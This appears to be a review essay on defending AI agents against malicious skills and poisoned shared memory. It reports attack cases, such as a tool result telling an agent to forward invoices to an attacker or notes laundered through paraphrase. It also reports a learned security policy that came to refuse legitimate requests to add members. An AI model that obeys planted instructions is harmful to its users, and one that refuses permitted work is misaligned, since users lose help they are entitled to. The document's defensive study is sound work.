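AIR calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, which is true only in a narrow sense. Attackers had been distributing malware through ClawHub since at least February. Plugin4Shell was new because the flaw was in the software that was supposed to enforce a review. AIR says millions of agents were vulnerable, but that figure is the number with the flaw, not the number broken into. AIR also says that customers of two of its products were not affected. Still, two of the developers changed their software in response, which is better evidence that the problem was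 real than anything in AIR's account.

AIR argues that a marketplace could not have fully solved the problem, because the agent itself fetches the pinned version. A company that kept the reviewed files in its own storage should have been protected, since the plugin's author could not have altered them there. Pinning takes less storage and effort than keeping a copy, but every installation still depends on the source. Anyone who relies on pinning can test it by changing a pinned plugin in their own repository and confirming that the agent refuses to install it.

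### Skills that were bad when copied

A matching hash shows that the agent has loaded the version the reviewer approved, but that version may have been harmful from the start. This matters for skills because many malicious ones consist of ordinary prose. A reviewer is likely to question a program that contacts an unknown server, but may overlook a sentence telling the agent to copy its results to an "audit" address.

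A reviewer can usefully test whether a skill does more than it declares. Unit 42, a security research group, applied this test automatically to all 49,943 skills listed in OpenClaw's registry in early 2026. A skill fails if it has an ability missing from its description or requests a permission it never uses, though Unit 42 found that an unused permission was almost always a harmless leftover from a template. The test suits the malaria example well, because a tool for looking up health statistics has no need to change them. It would have been less useful against AIR's skill, which was openly described as installing software from the linked documentation.

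### Recalling a skill

When Zenity reported the skills it had found, Vercel and Microsoft removed them from circulation. Zenity warned that people who had already installed them would remain at risk until they deleted their own copies. Frozen copies complicate this cleanup because they don't follow changes at the source, including a skill's removal, but they also make it easier for an owner to find the bad version, since the recorded hashes show exactly which agents have it.

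A recall also needs a channel to reach those agents, and any such channel is itself a live reference. The channel is less dangerous if a recall notice can disable a skill but never replace it. A false notice could then only disable a useful skill, though that skill might be one that checks for danger. The receiver therefore needs to verify who sent the notice, for example with a digital signature.

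Deleting a skill may not undo everything it did. Some skills tell the agent to write entries into MEMORY.md, SOUL.md or its other instruction files, and those entries can keep influencing the agent after the skill is deleted. VirusTotal gives no count of these skills, because legitimate skills also mention the files and its simple rules could not reliably distinguish the two. It recommends that no skill be able to change such files without the user's explicit approval. An owner who keeps dated copies of the files could also restore the version from before the installation, but would lose whatever the agent had learned since.

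### Skills that do harm only in combination

Reviewing skills one at a time can miss harm that arises only when they are used together, and freezing the reviewed copies does not prevent it. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026) describes attacks in which several altered skills each pass a scanner but together cause harm during an ordinary request, and in which undoing any one of the alterations removes the harm. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) extends the concern to skills that are individually benign. A skill that needs to read private files and another that needs to publish to the web could together expose those files.

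Checking every combination of skills soon becomes impractical. An agent with 20 skills has 190 possible pairs, and a twenty-first adds 20 more, not counting larger groups. Limiting what the skills can do together is more realistic. For example, an agent could load only the skills its current task requires, or need the user's approval to publish anything after reading private files.

Frozen copies give some protection against altered skills. The attack needs every one of the alterations, so an agent that still has the original version of even one of those skills is safe from that particular combination. Frozen copies don't help if the original skills are already dangerous together. An owner should therefore keep a record of all the skills an agent uses and review their combined permissions whenever a new one is added.

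## Quarantine in shared memory

An owner can freeze a finished skill, but freezing a shared memory would defeat its purpose, because agents add to it after every task. Quarantine lets the memory keep growing. How strict the quarantine checks should be depends partly on how much harm an unchecked item can do.

### One poisoned result and many later tasks

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured that harm in five open-source memory systems. A-MEM keeps linked notes, Mem0 extracts separate facts, and Graphiti builds a graph of people, things and their relations. Letta has several layers, including a core memory that stays in the agent's context. Memora links extracted facts to the episodes they came from.

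An agent worked through a series of ordinary office, travel, banking or chat tasks, starting each one with a fresh context and whatever the memory system retrieved. In one task, usually the first, the researchers added a malicious instruction to a single tool result, such as an e-mail claiming that the user wants all invoices forwarded to a certain address. They did not intervene again, so the instruction could affect later tasks only through memory.

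Earlier attacks reached memory in other ways. AgentPoison (2024) planted entries directly in the store, which required access that few outsiders have. MINJA (2025) needed only an ordinary user's queries and got malicious entries stored more than 95% of the time under favourable conditions, according to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026).

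The table gives four of MemoryDojo's measures for agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna. "Stored" is the share of runs in which a recognisable version of the poison reached memory. "Retrieved" is the share of later tasks for which the system returned any of it. The last two columns count the later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, and the runs in which this happened at least once. The arrows show the change after another model tuned the poison to each memory system.

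| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved | Later tasks affected | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% → 44.0% | 45.7% → 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% → 9.3% | 24.7% → 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% → 46.3% | 16.7% → 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% → 21.0% | 14.5% → 39.8% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% → 29.8% | 38.7% → 66.7% |

The share of later tasks affected is the retrieval rate multiplied by the chance that the agent acts on what it retrieves. For Letta, tuning raised the retrieval rate from 64.9% to 72.2% and the chance of acting from 23.6% to 64.1%, so it worked mostly by making the agent more likely to follow the poisoned instruction. Graphiti did well for a reason unrelated to security. It stored the poison, but its searches returned short statements about relations, which could leave out the instruction.

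A memory store is harder to poison when it already holds many legitimate entries. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memories with about 50 harmless conversations and mixed tasks from all four areas, the poison affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with Letta. But 45.2% of Memora's runs still went wrong at least once, because a run averaged about 22 tasks. Sunil and colleagues found that six legitimate memories cut the success rate of the MINJA attack on GPT-4o-mini from 62% to under 7%. A new shared store probably needs the strictest checks because it has few legitimate entries.

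### Poison in derived memories

When an agent obeys a poisoned memory, it also records the task, and the new record can contain the same instruction. A memory system may also add the poison to an older, harmless entry. Yang and colleagues found such derived entries in all five systems. With tuned poison in A-MEM, 62.8% of the tasks that retrieved any poison retrieved some of it from derived entries. The figure was lowest for Graphiti, at 37.3%. Deleting only the original poison would still have left poison in what these tasks retrieved, assuming the derived entries already existed.

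*MemPoison* (2026) found that deleting the poisoned entry and running the search again returned more than 90% of the affected answers to normal. The researchers knew which entry to delete, but an owner who has only noticed odd behaviour usually doesn't.

### Four checkpoints

*MAPLE-Guard*, published in August 2026, tries to stop the poison before it spreads. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE-Guard*, designed it for teams in which agents have private memories and can promote items to a shared one. A fixed program gives each item a risk score r between 0 and 1, which is a weighted sum of eight signals:

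r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₈r₈

The item's source and its route through the system account for 44% of the score's weight. Most of the rest depends on the item's wording, such as claims that it has already proved successful. No language model calculates the score, so text in a memory cannot persuade the scorer to raise its rating the way the infectious text did in Lee and Tiwari's simulated towns.

The program first checks items when they are written to memory. It rejects text that seems to contain passwords or keys, labels doubtful items as unverified, and quarantines high-risk items. Quarantined items stay in storage, but no agent can retrieve them.

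At retrieval, the program ranks active items by relevance, past usefulness and trust, deducts for risk, and blocks the riskiest. It scores them again at this stage because an item that looked harmless when saved may look suspicious next to a particular request.

The limits are strictest when an item moves from private to shared memory. The item is quarantined if its risk score reaches 0.34, compared with 0.48 at retrieval, or if its trust is below 0.62. When another agent tries to reuse a shared item, a final check confirms that the item is still active and that this agent may see it.

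After each task, the program raises the trust of every memory used by 0.03 if the task succeeded and lowers it by 0.05 if it failed.

### Results with and without the guard

Xiong and colleagues tested teams of eight agents, three of them controlled by an attacker, on five benchmarks. Each benchmark had its own attack, including versions of MINJA and AgentPoison. An answer counted as harmed if an honest agent retrieved poison and then got the task wrong. A task counted as solved if at least half of the honest agents were right, or more than half on the last two benchmarks. The arrows run from results with no defence to results with MAPLE-Guard.

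| Benchmark | Qwen 3.5: answers harmed | Qwen 3.5: tasks solved | Gemma 4: answers harmed | Gemma 4: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 51.4% → 0.3% | 46.7% → 89.5% | 75.1% → 5.8% | 22.0% → 56.2% |
| LongMemEval (recall of long histories) | 38.2% → 0.9% | 54.0% → 74.3% | 67.8% → 0.7% | 38.2% → 42.3% |
| AppWorld (choosing app actions) | 34.7% → 0.2% | 42.5% → 99.8% | 68.8% → 0.0% | 24.1% → 95.3% |
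| CSQA (common-sense questions) | 37.7% → 23.6% | 68.3% → 79.5% | 28.7% → 21.8% | 75.1% → 78.7% |
| InjectAgent (tool use) | 20.6% → 4.9% | 79.8% → 98.3% | 84.4% → 56.1% | 14.8% → 33.3% |

The guard nearly eliminated the harm on the first three benchmarks, where the attacks were designed for memory. It reduced harm much less on CSQA, and on InjectAgent with Gemma more than half of the answers were still harmed. PIGuard, a trained prompt-injection detector that screened only retrieved memories, lowered that share to 32.3%. The two defenses work well together. On LongMemEval with Gemma, agents solved 55.4% of tasks with PIGuard alone and 69.6% with both.

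In a controlled AppWorld test with Gemma, using all four checkpoints instead of filtering only retrieval cut the rate of harmed answers from 21.6% to 0.1%. In a separate test on LongMemEval, removing the promotion check caused the largest increase in harmed answers, from 0.9% to 14.5%. This fits what promotion does, since it spreads one agent's mistakes to the whole team.

The guard did little harm to performance when nobody was attacking. Across ten tests, it changed the share of tasks solved by between −1.5 and +7.0 points. Most of the changes were gains, perhaps because ranking memories by past usefulness also helps with ordinary tasks. Larger groups are more of a concern, because the guard reduced harmed answers only from 26.5% to 23.2% with 30 agents and from 24.3% to 21.8% with 50. These small reductions are weak support for using it in a store with thousands of readers.

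### Honest records and known outcomes

Xiong and colleagues assume that the records of an item's origin are genuine. They acknowledge that forged records could get past the guard, but they did not test this. In their experiments, the memory software wrote most of these records itself, and an agent's owner can arrange the same within one system. In a store open to strangers, the contributor may supply the record, so the record needs a signature or some other proof. The researchers also set some starting values in the CSQA test using knowledge of which agents were attackers, which no real guard would have.

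The guard also depends on feedback about whether each task succeeded, which came from the benchmark's answer key. Without that feedback, harmed answers in the controlled AppWorld test rose from 0.1% to 16.3%, and the share of tasks solved fell from 88.4% to 67.7%. Real agents seldom have an answer key, so their systems use substitutes such as automatic tests, which can reward cheating, as they did in Vaid's experiments.

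### Separate stores for candidates and trusted memories

A guard can depend less on scores if it limits what form a trusted memory may take. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, divide memory into two stores. Summaries, the agent's own notes, tool results and outside text can enter only the candidate store, whose contents never load automatically. A candidate c moves to the trusted store only under this rule:

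Promote(c) = 1 if and only if Schema(c) ∧ SourceAllowed(c) ∧ ScopeAllowed(c) ∧ Auth(c) ≤ A_max ∧ TTL(c) ≤ T_max

The symbol ∧ means "and". The candidate must fit an approved form, come from a permitted kind of source, apply only where the system allows, and have authority and a lifetime within set limits. The language model can propose a candidate but cannot approve one. The agent later receives only a fixed rendering of the approved fields, without the original text.

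The lifetime limit would help with a mistake that can happen without a clever attack. In an example from *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), an agent reads a supplier's document about a payment procedure that is valid until 30 June. It saves the payment details without the date, and in July it sends money to an obsolete account. A form with a required expiry field would have kept the date, but it could not show whether the account number was ever right.

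Zha and Wang add a restriction for text that an agent must read before anyone can check it, such as an incoming e-mail. Once the agent has read it, the surrounding software blocks risky actions, including messaging other agents, or requires approval for them. Only a check outside the model can lift the restriction. They tested the whole defence on one agent framework and report that it blocked every attack they had demonstrated while ordinary work continued. They don't report how often it wrongly rejected memories.

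That rate could be high for shared lessons, because a skill consists largely of free-form instructions for future tasks and executable commands, and both fail the form check. Typed memory therefore suits contact details, deadlines and preferences better than advice on how to do something. MAPLE-Guard can accept such advice, but it has to judge the advice's wording.

*PerMIT* (2026) replaces the form with a person's confirmation. When the user sees an untrusted entry and accepts it, the system creates a trusted copy of exactly the text it displayed. The original stays untrusted. If the agent requests an untrusted entry directly, it gets the same reply as for one that does not exist.

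### Two lessons in quarantine

Suppose that after a failed download, one agent saves a useful lesson, to fetch the file from the company's backup server with the certificate check left on, and another saves a harmful one, to turn the check off. Both lessons start in private memory with a trust of 0.50 and need 0.62 for promotion. Each agent uses its lesson once a day. The steps and the threshold come from MAPLE-Guard, although its software can also recalculate trust from an item's origin.

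With the check turned off, every download appears to succeed, so trust in the harmful lesson rises to 0.53, 0.56, 0.59 and 0.62 over four days. The backup server happens to be down on the third day, so trust in the useful lesson falls from 0.56 to 0.51 and doesn't pass 0.62 until the seventh. The harmful lesson therefore leaves quarantine three days before the useful one if lessons are judged only by results.

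The same arithmetic creates a problem for lessons about difficult work. If a task succeeds with probability p, trust changes on average by

0.03p − 0.05(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above 62.5%. A lesson that doubled the success rate on a hard task from 30% to 60% would tend to lose trust over time. A fairer measure would compare success with and without the lesson.

Suppose the system also quarantines any lesson about certificate checks. This stops the harmful lesson on the first day, but it also stops the useful one, which is a false rejection. Since agents can't use either lesson, neither can build a track record of success to earn trust, and the useful one will stay in quarantine until it is released on other grounds.

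A test on an isolated machine can distinguish a harmful lesson from a useful one. The machine tries to download a file from a fake server with an invalid certificate, and a genuine backup server is also available. An agent with the harmful lesson accepts the fake file, while an agent with the useful lesson refuses it and gets the real file from the backup. The system then releases the useful lesson, but only within the company's network and with an expiry date. If the test takes place on day ten and the problem has taken ten minutes a day from each of 20 other agents, they have lost about 33 hours in total. Testing the most needed lessons first would reduce this lost time.

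Releasing harmless items also matters for performance. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes a defence that weakens suspicious memories and then gradually restores the good ones. On EHRAgent, one of the agents tested, accuracy was 85.03% at the best restoration rate and 67.38% with no restoration.

### How much good memory a filter rejects

Many systems use a language model to decide what to save, because it can judge unfamiliar wording. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested this approach on personal assistants that receive malicious e-mails and calendar invitations. Without a defence, about 98% of the malicious content entered memory, and around 60% of the attacks later changed what the assistant did. A trained prompt-injection detector caught none of the malicious content.

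The AM-Sentry defence has three policies for saving memories. Under the most lenient, a model judges only whether a memory would be useful. The middle policy scores the memory's origin, reliability, type and usefulness. Under the strictest, a model applies a seven-point checklist, then a second model checks for signs that the text manipulated the first. A separate screen can check memories again when an agent retrieves them.

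The strictest policy let in an average of 15% of the poison with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judges, but 77% with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the retrieval screen brought the attacks' overall success rate below 12% for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama.

The defence made the assistants only slightly less useful. Torres and colleagues tested them on recalling facts and carrying out tasks after a simulated working week. With A-MEM, the assistants' answers were scored from 0 to 1 on how closely they matched the reference; the score fell by at most 0.04, and the assistants chose the right tools about as often as before. Llama lost more good memories because it rejected honest and malicious items alike. These results are encouraging, but none of the attackers knew about the defence or adapted to it.

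A filter that works with one model can fail completely with another. Sunil and colleagues tested a trust filter on two older models under a stream of attacks. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 memories it considered, which kept out the poison but left the agent with no memories to use. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 memories and gave each one full trust, including 54 that were poisoned. A second filter, applied at retrieval and based on the same trust scores, would have passed all 54. An owner who changes the model behind a filter should therefore retest the filter with both good and bad memories.

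### A defence that learned to refuse honest requests

Some defences write their own rules after each attack, and these rules can be wrong, like any other shared or stored lesson. Noor and Jiang (2026) studied one such defence, called SED, in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*. In SED, a model judges whether a session did harm, and if so, another step turns the session into a security rule for later use.

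The researchers hid an instruction in outside text that told an agent to add a stranger to a private chat channel. When the agent obeyed, SED correctly classified this as harmful. SED should have learned to ignore membership requests from untrusted text, but it tended to learn that adding members was itself dangerous. The agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to invite or add people before this episode, but only 18 afterwards. It still solved unrelated tasks, and none of 60 further injection attempts succeeded.

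This can also happen without an attacker. SED's judge sometimes marked ordinary requests, such as adding a colleague from the same company, as harmful, and SED could then learn a rule against them. More direct attempts to corrupt SED all failed. Three models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, did not follow the original injection, so SED had no harmful session to learn from.

Noor and Jiang tried two partial remedies. Showing SED a similar but legitimate request alongside the attack raised success on honest requests from 52% to 82% in a second batch of runs. The other remedy is a form of quarantine in which each rule is checked before SED saves it. A model invents eight legitimate requests and checks whether the rule would block them, while a fixed program checks whether the rule distinguishes the user's own requests from outside text. SED must then narrow a rule that is too broad.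 This raised success to 88%. On another agent model, gpt-oss-120b, the paired example did better than the check, with 72% success compared with 60%.

Eight requests are a reasonable number for catching very broad rules. A rule that blocks 20% of honest requests would block at least one of eight independent examples 83% of the time, but a rule that blocks 2% would do so only about 15% of the time. Detecting rare false refusals therefore requires other evidence, such as user complaints.

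### Clean-up and rollback

If poison gets through quarantine, the owner has to remove it without destroying useful memories. In MemSecBench, Chen and colleagues tested OpenClaw and Hermes agents on 310 cases for each of 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. The poison persisted in 84.2% of cases. When the agents were then asked to repair their memory, without being told which item was bad, they removed or neutralised the poison and kept the required good memories in 56.1% of the poisoned cases.

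One approach is to withdraw everything that might be affected first and decide afterwards what can return. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, follow the record of which items came from which. Their system withdraws the bad source and every item derived from it, then tries to rebuild the derived items from the sources that remain. It releases a rebuilt item only if the item passes a test and everything it depends on has also been repaired. To save effort, it chooses which items to rebuild by maximising

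Σ(wᵢ − λcᵢ)xᵢ

where xᵢ is 1 if it rebuilds item i and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is the item's value, cᵢ is the cost of repair and λ sets how much cost matters.

Six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items available after a source had been deleted, corrected or replaced. MemoRepair left none available, which its design guarantees if the record of derivations is complete. But after deletions, it restored only 22.4% of the repairable withdrawn items in one benchmark and 5.1% in another, and trying to repair everything would have restored only slightly more. It restored more after corrections, 45.1% and 33.1%, because a corrected source can support the new versions.

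The record of derivations also has to cover decisions. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), agents had access to both a withdrawn fact and its replacement, and still took the unsafe action in 44.1% of 1,620 runs. If an agent then writes down what it decided, the store gains an ordinary, current record that a filter for withdrawn facts would not hide. *MemCut* (2026) found that after ordinary deletion, 85–99% of deleted facts could still be worked out from related entries that remained. The paper studies secrets, but a false belief might survive in the same way.

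*memorywire* (2026) compared seven ways to recover a memory store with 30 poisoned entries. Methods were scored on removing the poison, keeping good memories and preventing the poison from returning, so doing nothing and deleting everything both scored 0. The best method, deleting all entries from untrusted sources, scored 0.64 out of 1. It failed when a harmful instruction was part of an otherwise good memory from a trusted source. No automatic method could separate the instruction from the memory, so memorywire sends such entries to quarantine for a person to examine.

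Rollback restores an earlier copy of the whole store, so the owner needs to know only roughly when the poison arrived and doesn't have to find it. Rollback can also discard good entries. If agents add 20 entries a day and the owner discovers the poison after 30 days, rollback loses 600 entries, even if only 40 of them came from the poison. The owner can recover some of the good ones by sending the newer entries through quarantine again after the rollback, starting with those that have no recorded link to the poison.

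*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, lists rollback itself as a target for attack. An attacker who could trigger a rollback might erase a recent warning or restore an entry the owner had removed. An agent should therefore not be able to start a rollback on its own authority, and the owner should keep the newer version, inactive, until they have checked the restored one.

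## Signed origins and what they prove

MAPLE-Guard and MemoRepair both depend on genuine records of where each memory came from. Provenance attestation makes those records much harder to forge. Programmers already use it for software packages, and some companies now apply it to skills. It is harder to apply to memories because language models keep rewriting them.

### Hashes, signatures and records of each step

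A matching hash shows that an item is unchanged, and a digital signature also identifies the signer. The signer keeps a private key secret and has a public key that anyone can have. A program combines the private key with the item's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it.

An attestation is a signed record of how an item was made. It includes the item's hash, so nobody can attach the attestation to a different item without detection.

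Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019), in *in-toto*, linked such statements into a chain. The owner of a software project signs a layout, which lists the steps, who may perform each one and which files pass between them. Whoever performs a step signs a record containing the hashes of the files that went in and came out. The user's computer then checks that every step has a record from a permitted signer, and that for each file passed on

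H(output of one step) = H(input of the next)

The steps in making a shared skill might be collecting sessions, distilling a lesson, testing it and publishing the result. The hashes would not match if somebody swapped the file between distilling and testing, and the test record would be missing if nobody ran the test.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification that sets levels of protection for such records. At Build Level 1, a record exists, but anyone could forge it. At Level 2, a hosted build service signs the record. At Level 3, the service must also prevent builds from influencing one another and keep the signing key away from the code it builds.

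Sigstore is a free service that lets people sign items without managing long-lived keys. The signer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that is valid for about ten minutes. The signer's software signs the item with a temporary key, then discards it. A permanent public log records the signature and the certificate.

### Valid records on malicious packages

An attestation can help investigators even when it does not stop an attack. In December 2024, attackers published malicious versions of the software package Ultralytics. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that the first batch came through the project's own release process and had valid attestations. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen access token, and those files had no attestations, so investigators could tell the batches apart. A registry's ordinary signature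 would not have distinguished them, because a registry signs whatever an account uploads.

A malicious package can carry a valid attestation. In the Mini Shai-Hulud attack of May 2026, attackers planted code in a cache that the TanStack project's release process later used (SLSA, 2026). The code took the process's identity token from memory and published 84 malicious packages, with valid attestations that named the correct project and release process. The build service offered only Level 2 protection. Level 3 would have blocked this route, but it would not have stopped a similar attack in June. Unit 42 reports that in that attack somebody used a Red Hat employee's account to add malicious code without review. It affected at least 32 packages, and their provenance was again valid.

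Both of Level 3's requirements matter for agents. An agent reads strangers' text while it works, so a separate program should hold the signing key and write the record. Isolation is harder, because memory exists to let one session influence the next. An agent's record would therefore have to list as inputs all the memories the agent read, much as a build record lists source files.

### Signed skills

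In March 2026, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* still listed a Sigstore-like signing system for skills as future work. NVIDIA now signs its own skills. Under the procedure in NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, the publisher scans the skill, deals with any findings, completes a card describing the skill and then signs the whole folder, including the main instructions, scripts and reference files. A strict check fails if anyone has added a file since signing.

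NVIDIA says that signing does not prove a skill is safe. AIR's brand-design skill could have passed a signature check like this even after AIR changed the linked page, because that page was outside the folder. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that a signature's value also depends on how carefully the signer examined the skill.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) bases a skill's permissions on whether it has been verified. An agent using an unverified skill needs a person's approval for every irreversible action. With a verified skill, it needs approval only for actions the skill didn't declare. This is a better use of a signature than a marketplace badge, because users can't ignore it as easily.

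Signing an agent's skills does not verify its memories. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes a certificate that lists the hashes of an agent's skills and becomes invalid if any of them changes. The certificate excludes memories so that the agent can keep learning. An agent could therefore read a poisoned memory and still present a valid certificate.

### What a valid signature leaves open

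A valid signature on a note shows which key signed it and that the text has not changed since. An attestation can also record the steps that produced the note, as far as the signing program could observe them. Neither proves that the note is true, and even a true note may be dangerous to follow.

Signatures also do not show whether two notes rest on separate evidence. If two agents read the same web page and each signs a note about it, a receiver sees valid signatures from different keys. If attestations listed the hash of every page read, the receiver could detect the shared page. But two differently worded pages based on the same press release would have different hashes, so the receiver would miss that common source.

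### Authority that stays with the origin

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, proposes a rule for memories that a model will rewrite. In the system, called TMA-NM, software outside the model labels each item with its origin when it enters memory, based on the channel it arrived on and never on its wording. User statements and output from trusted tools can justify consequential actions, such as making a payment, changing a setting or sending out data. The agent's own notes can inform these actions, and outside text has no authority over them.

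An attacker may try to make outside text look more trustworthy than it is, which Louck calls laundering. For example, an agent may summarize a web page, so the claim reads like the agent's own finding. A trusted tool may repeat text that the attacker supplied. The attacker may also plant the same claim in several places so that the sources seem to agree.

TMA-NM blocks the first two routes by letting a new item have no more trust than its least trusted input:

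T(new item) ≤ min(T(input 1), …, T(input n))

Programmers call this kind of rule information-flow control. *SPA* (2026) uses the same rule for trust and a matching one for secrecy, under which a result is at least as confidential as its most sensitive input.

Summarizing a claim must not raise its authority, because rewriting a claim neither checks it nor adds evidence. Otherwise, an attacker's claim would gain authority whenever an agent summarized it in its notes, which agents do routinely.

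Agents still need a way to give outside information authority, or they could never act on it. TMA-NM allows an action if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value the action depends on, such as an account number. Copies of the original claim do not count as confirmation. Otherwise, the user can authorize the action. That approval works once and covers only one tool, value and amount, so an attacker cannot reuse it for a different payment.

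### One claim and two agents

Suppose a web page claims that a company's paper supplier has a new bank account. Agent A reads the page while researching suppliers, writes in its own words that the account has changed, and saves the note in a store it shares with agent B. A week later, B receives an invoice from the supplier.

Without an origin label, B finds a plausible note from a colleague. A valid signature from A would increase the risk if B took it as a reason to believe the note. With TMA-NM's rule, the note has the same low authority as the web page.

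| What B might do | Note without an origin label | Note labelled as outside text |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the user about the claim | Allowed, but B can name only A as the source | Allowed, and B can name the web page |
| Look up the account in the company's supplier register | Allowed, but B may see no need | Allowed |
| Pay the new account because of the note | Allowed | Blocked |
| Pay after the register and the bank both confirm the account | Allowed | Allowed |
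| Pay after the user approves this payment | Allowed | Allowed |

If a third agent reads the page and saves a similar note, B still isn't allowed to pay. A note that B writes based on A's has no more authority than A's.

The example assumes that one memory system serves both agents and can trace where A got the claim. Louck does not cover memory shared between agents, but suggests linking several labelling systems as a next step. If A belonged to another company, B's software could not observe A's sources. It would need a signed record from A's memory software, and B's owner would have to decide how far to trust that software. B would also have to keep the record with the note. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) warns that an authenticated message can still contain malicious instructions, and that an agent may no longer have the verified origin when it needs it.

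Without such a record, the safe choice is to treat everything from the other company as outside text. B could still use a tip about formatting a report, but it could not change a security setting based on a shared lesson alone.

### What the machine-checked proofs establish

Louck described the memory system in TLA⁺, a language for specifying how systems behave, and had a program examine every state the system could reach. This model had three places for memories, at most two sessions and a threshold of two independent sources.

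The program found an attack on any gate that judges memories by their wording or by a derivation record that rewriting can break. The attack has three steps: store outside text, paraphrase it, and act on it. Another attack succeeded when the system did not label items as they entered memory. Under TMA-NM's full rules, outside text could not cause a consequential action without the required confirmation or approval in any of the 3,270 reachable states.

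To extend the result beyond this small model, Louck used the program to check that no single step from a state meeting the security condition could break that condition. The check covered every such state in the model, including unreachable ones. Louck argued partly by hand that the result holds for any number of memories and sessions, and left a fully mechanized version for later.

The proofs assume that every origin label is correct, that the attacker cannot break the cryptography and that nobody else controls the user's approvals. The result then follows almost by definition, because paraphrasing changes only a memory's text and the gate never reads the text. That is a good reason to design a gate this way, but the difficulty becomes labeling data correctly, and a trusted tool that an attacker has taken over will produce data with the wrong labels.

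Requiring two sources limits this danger only if compromising one doesn't also compromise the other. In a test on three models, attacks never succeeded with one compromised source but succeeded 67% of the time with two independent ones. Attacks using two compromised sources from the same provider also succeeded 67% of the time when the system counted the sources separately, but never when it treated them as one. If each source had a 1% chance of being under an attacker's control, two independent sources would both be compromised one time in 10,000, while two that share a database might both be compromised one time in 100.

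### Test results

Louck compared TMA-NM with versions of three other kinds of defence on eight models, most from 2025. The last column counts legitimate actions based on unconfirmed outside information.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Unconfirmed legitimate actions carried out without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Judging the content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
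| Tracking derivation | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Information-flow control within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The third alternative assumes that stored memories are clean, so it was bound to fail here. Tracking derivation did better when Louck made it block anything with an unclear history. That stopped attacks that had been summarized, but 74% of attacks repeated by a trusted tool still succeeded. The defence also blocked every legitimate action whose history was unclear.

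In wider tests, TMA-NM stopped all 4,032 attack attempts in one study and all 1,152 in another. The second study used four published attacks, which succeeded 38.2% of the time with no defence. Because TMA-NM applies a fixed rule, these results mainly confirm that the software followed the rule. They are weaker evidence of how it would perform in a deployment where labels might be wrong. In one of the studies, the software also matched text to work out which memory had supplied a value, and an attacker could evade this by disguising the value.

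TMA-NM allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. When Louck removed the means of confirming outside information, the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. False memories could still influence the agents' answers, because the rule restricts only consequential actions.

### Labels that models read and labels that software enforces

The drawbacks of asking the user are easier to judge from an independent test. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested six current models as office assistants in 60 simulated sessions. Each model was exposed to 150 planted items, such as a false payment account. In one condition, the model could see where each memory came from but did not have to act on that information. In another, software enforced rules based largely on Louck's. The first three columns of figures give the share of planted items that caused a wrong action.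 The last three give the share of requests completed correctly without involving the user in runs without an attacker.

| Model | Attacks: no defence | Attacks: labels shown | Attacks: labels enforced | Unaided work: no defence | Unaided work: labels shown | Unaided work: labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
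| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Labels alone worked far better than Lee and Tiwari's sender tags had in 2024, though only with some models. In all 990 cases where a model used a memory and had both a trusted and an untrusted one available, it chose the trusted one. But when asked to act with only untrusted memories available, Terra used them in 145 of 214 cases and Llama in 347 of 349, while Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never did. This matters for shared knowledge because agents consult it mostly when they lack information of their own.

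Enforcement left some risk because users make mistakes. The 5% for Llama comes from a simulated user who approved one bad request in ten. When the user approved half of them, the figure rose to 15.3%. The planted texts were also simple and did not adapt to the defence, so real attackers might do better.

Enforcing the labels interrupted most models' work less than only showing them. When the labels were only shown, the memory system could merge a user's statement with an outside note on the same subject. The merged entry took the lower trust level and the earlier expiry date, so the agent later had to ask for something the user had already told it. With enforcement, the system never merged entries with different trust levels. The agent usually had to ask the user once about each legitimate outside fact, and the system then stored the answer as the user's own statement.

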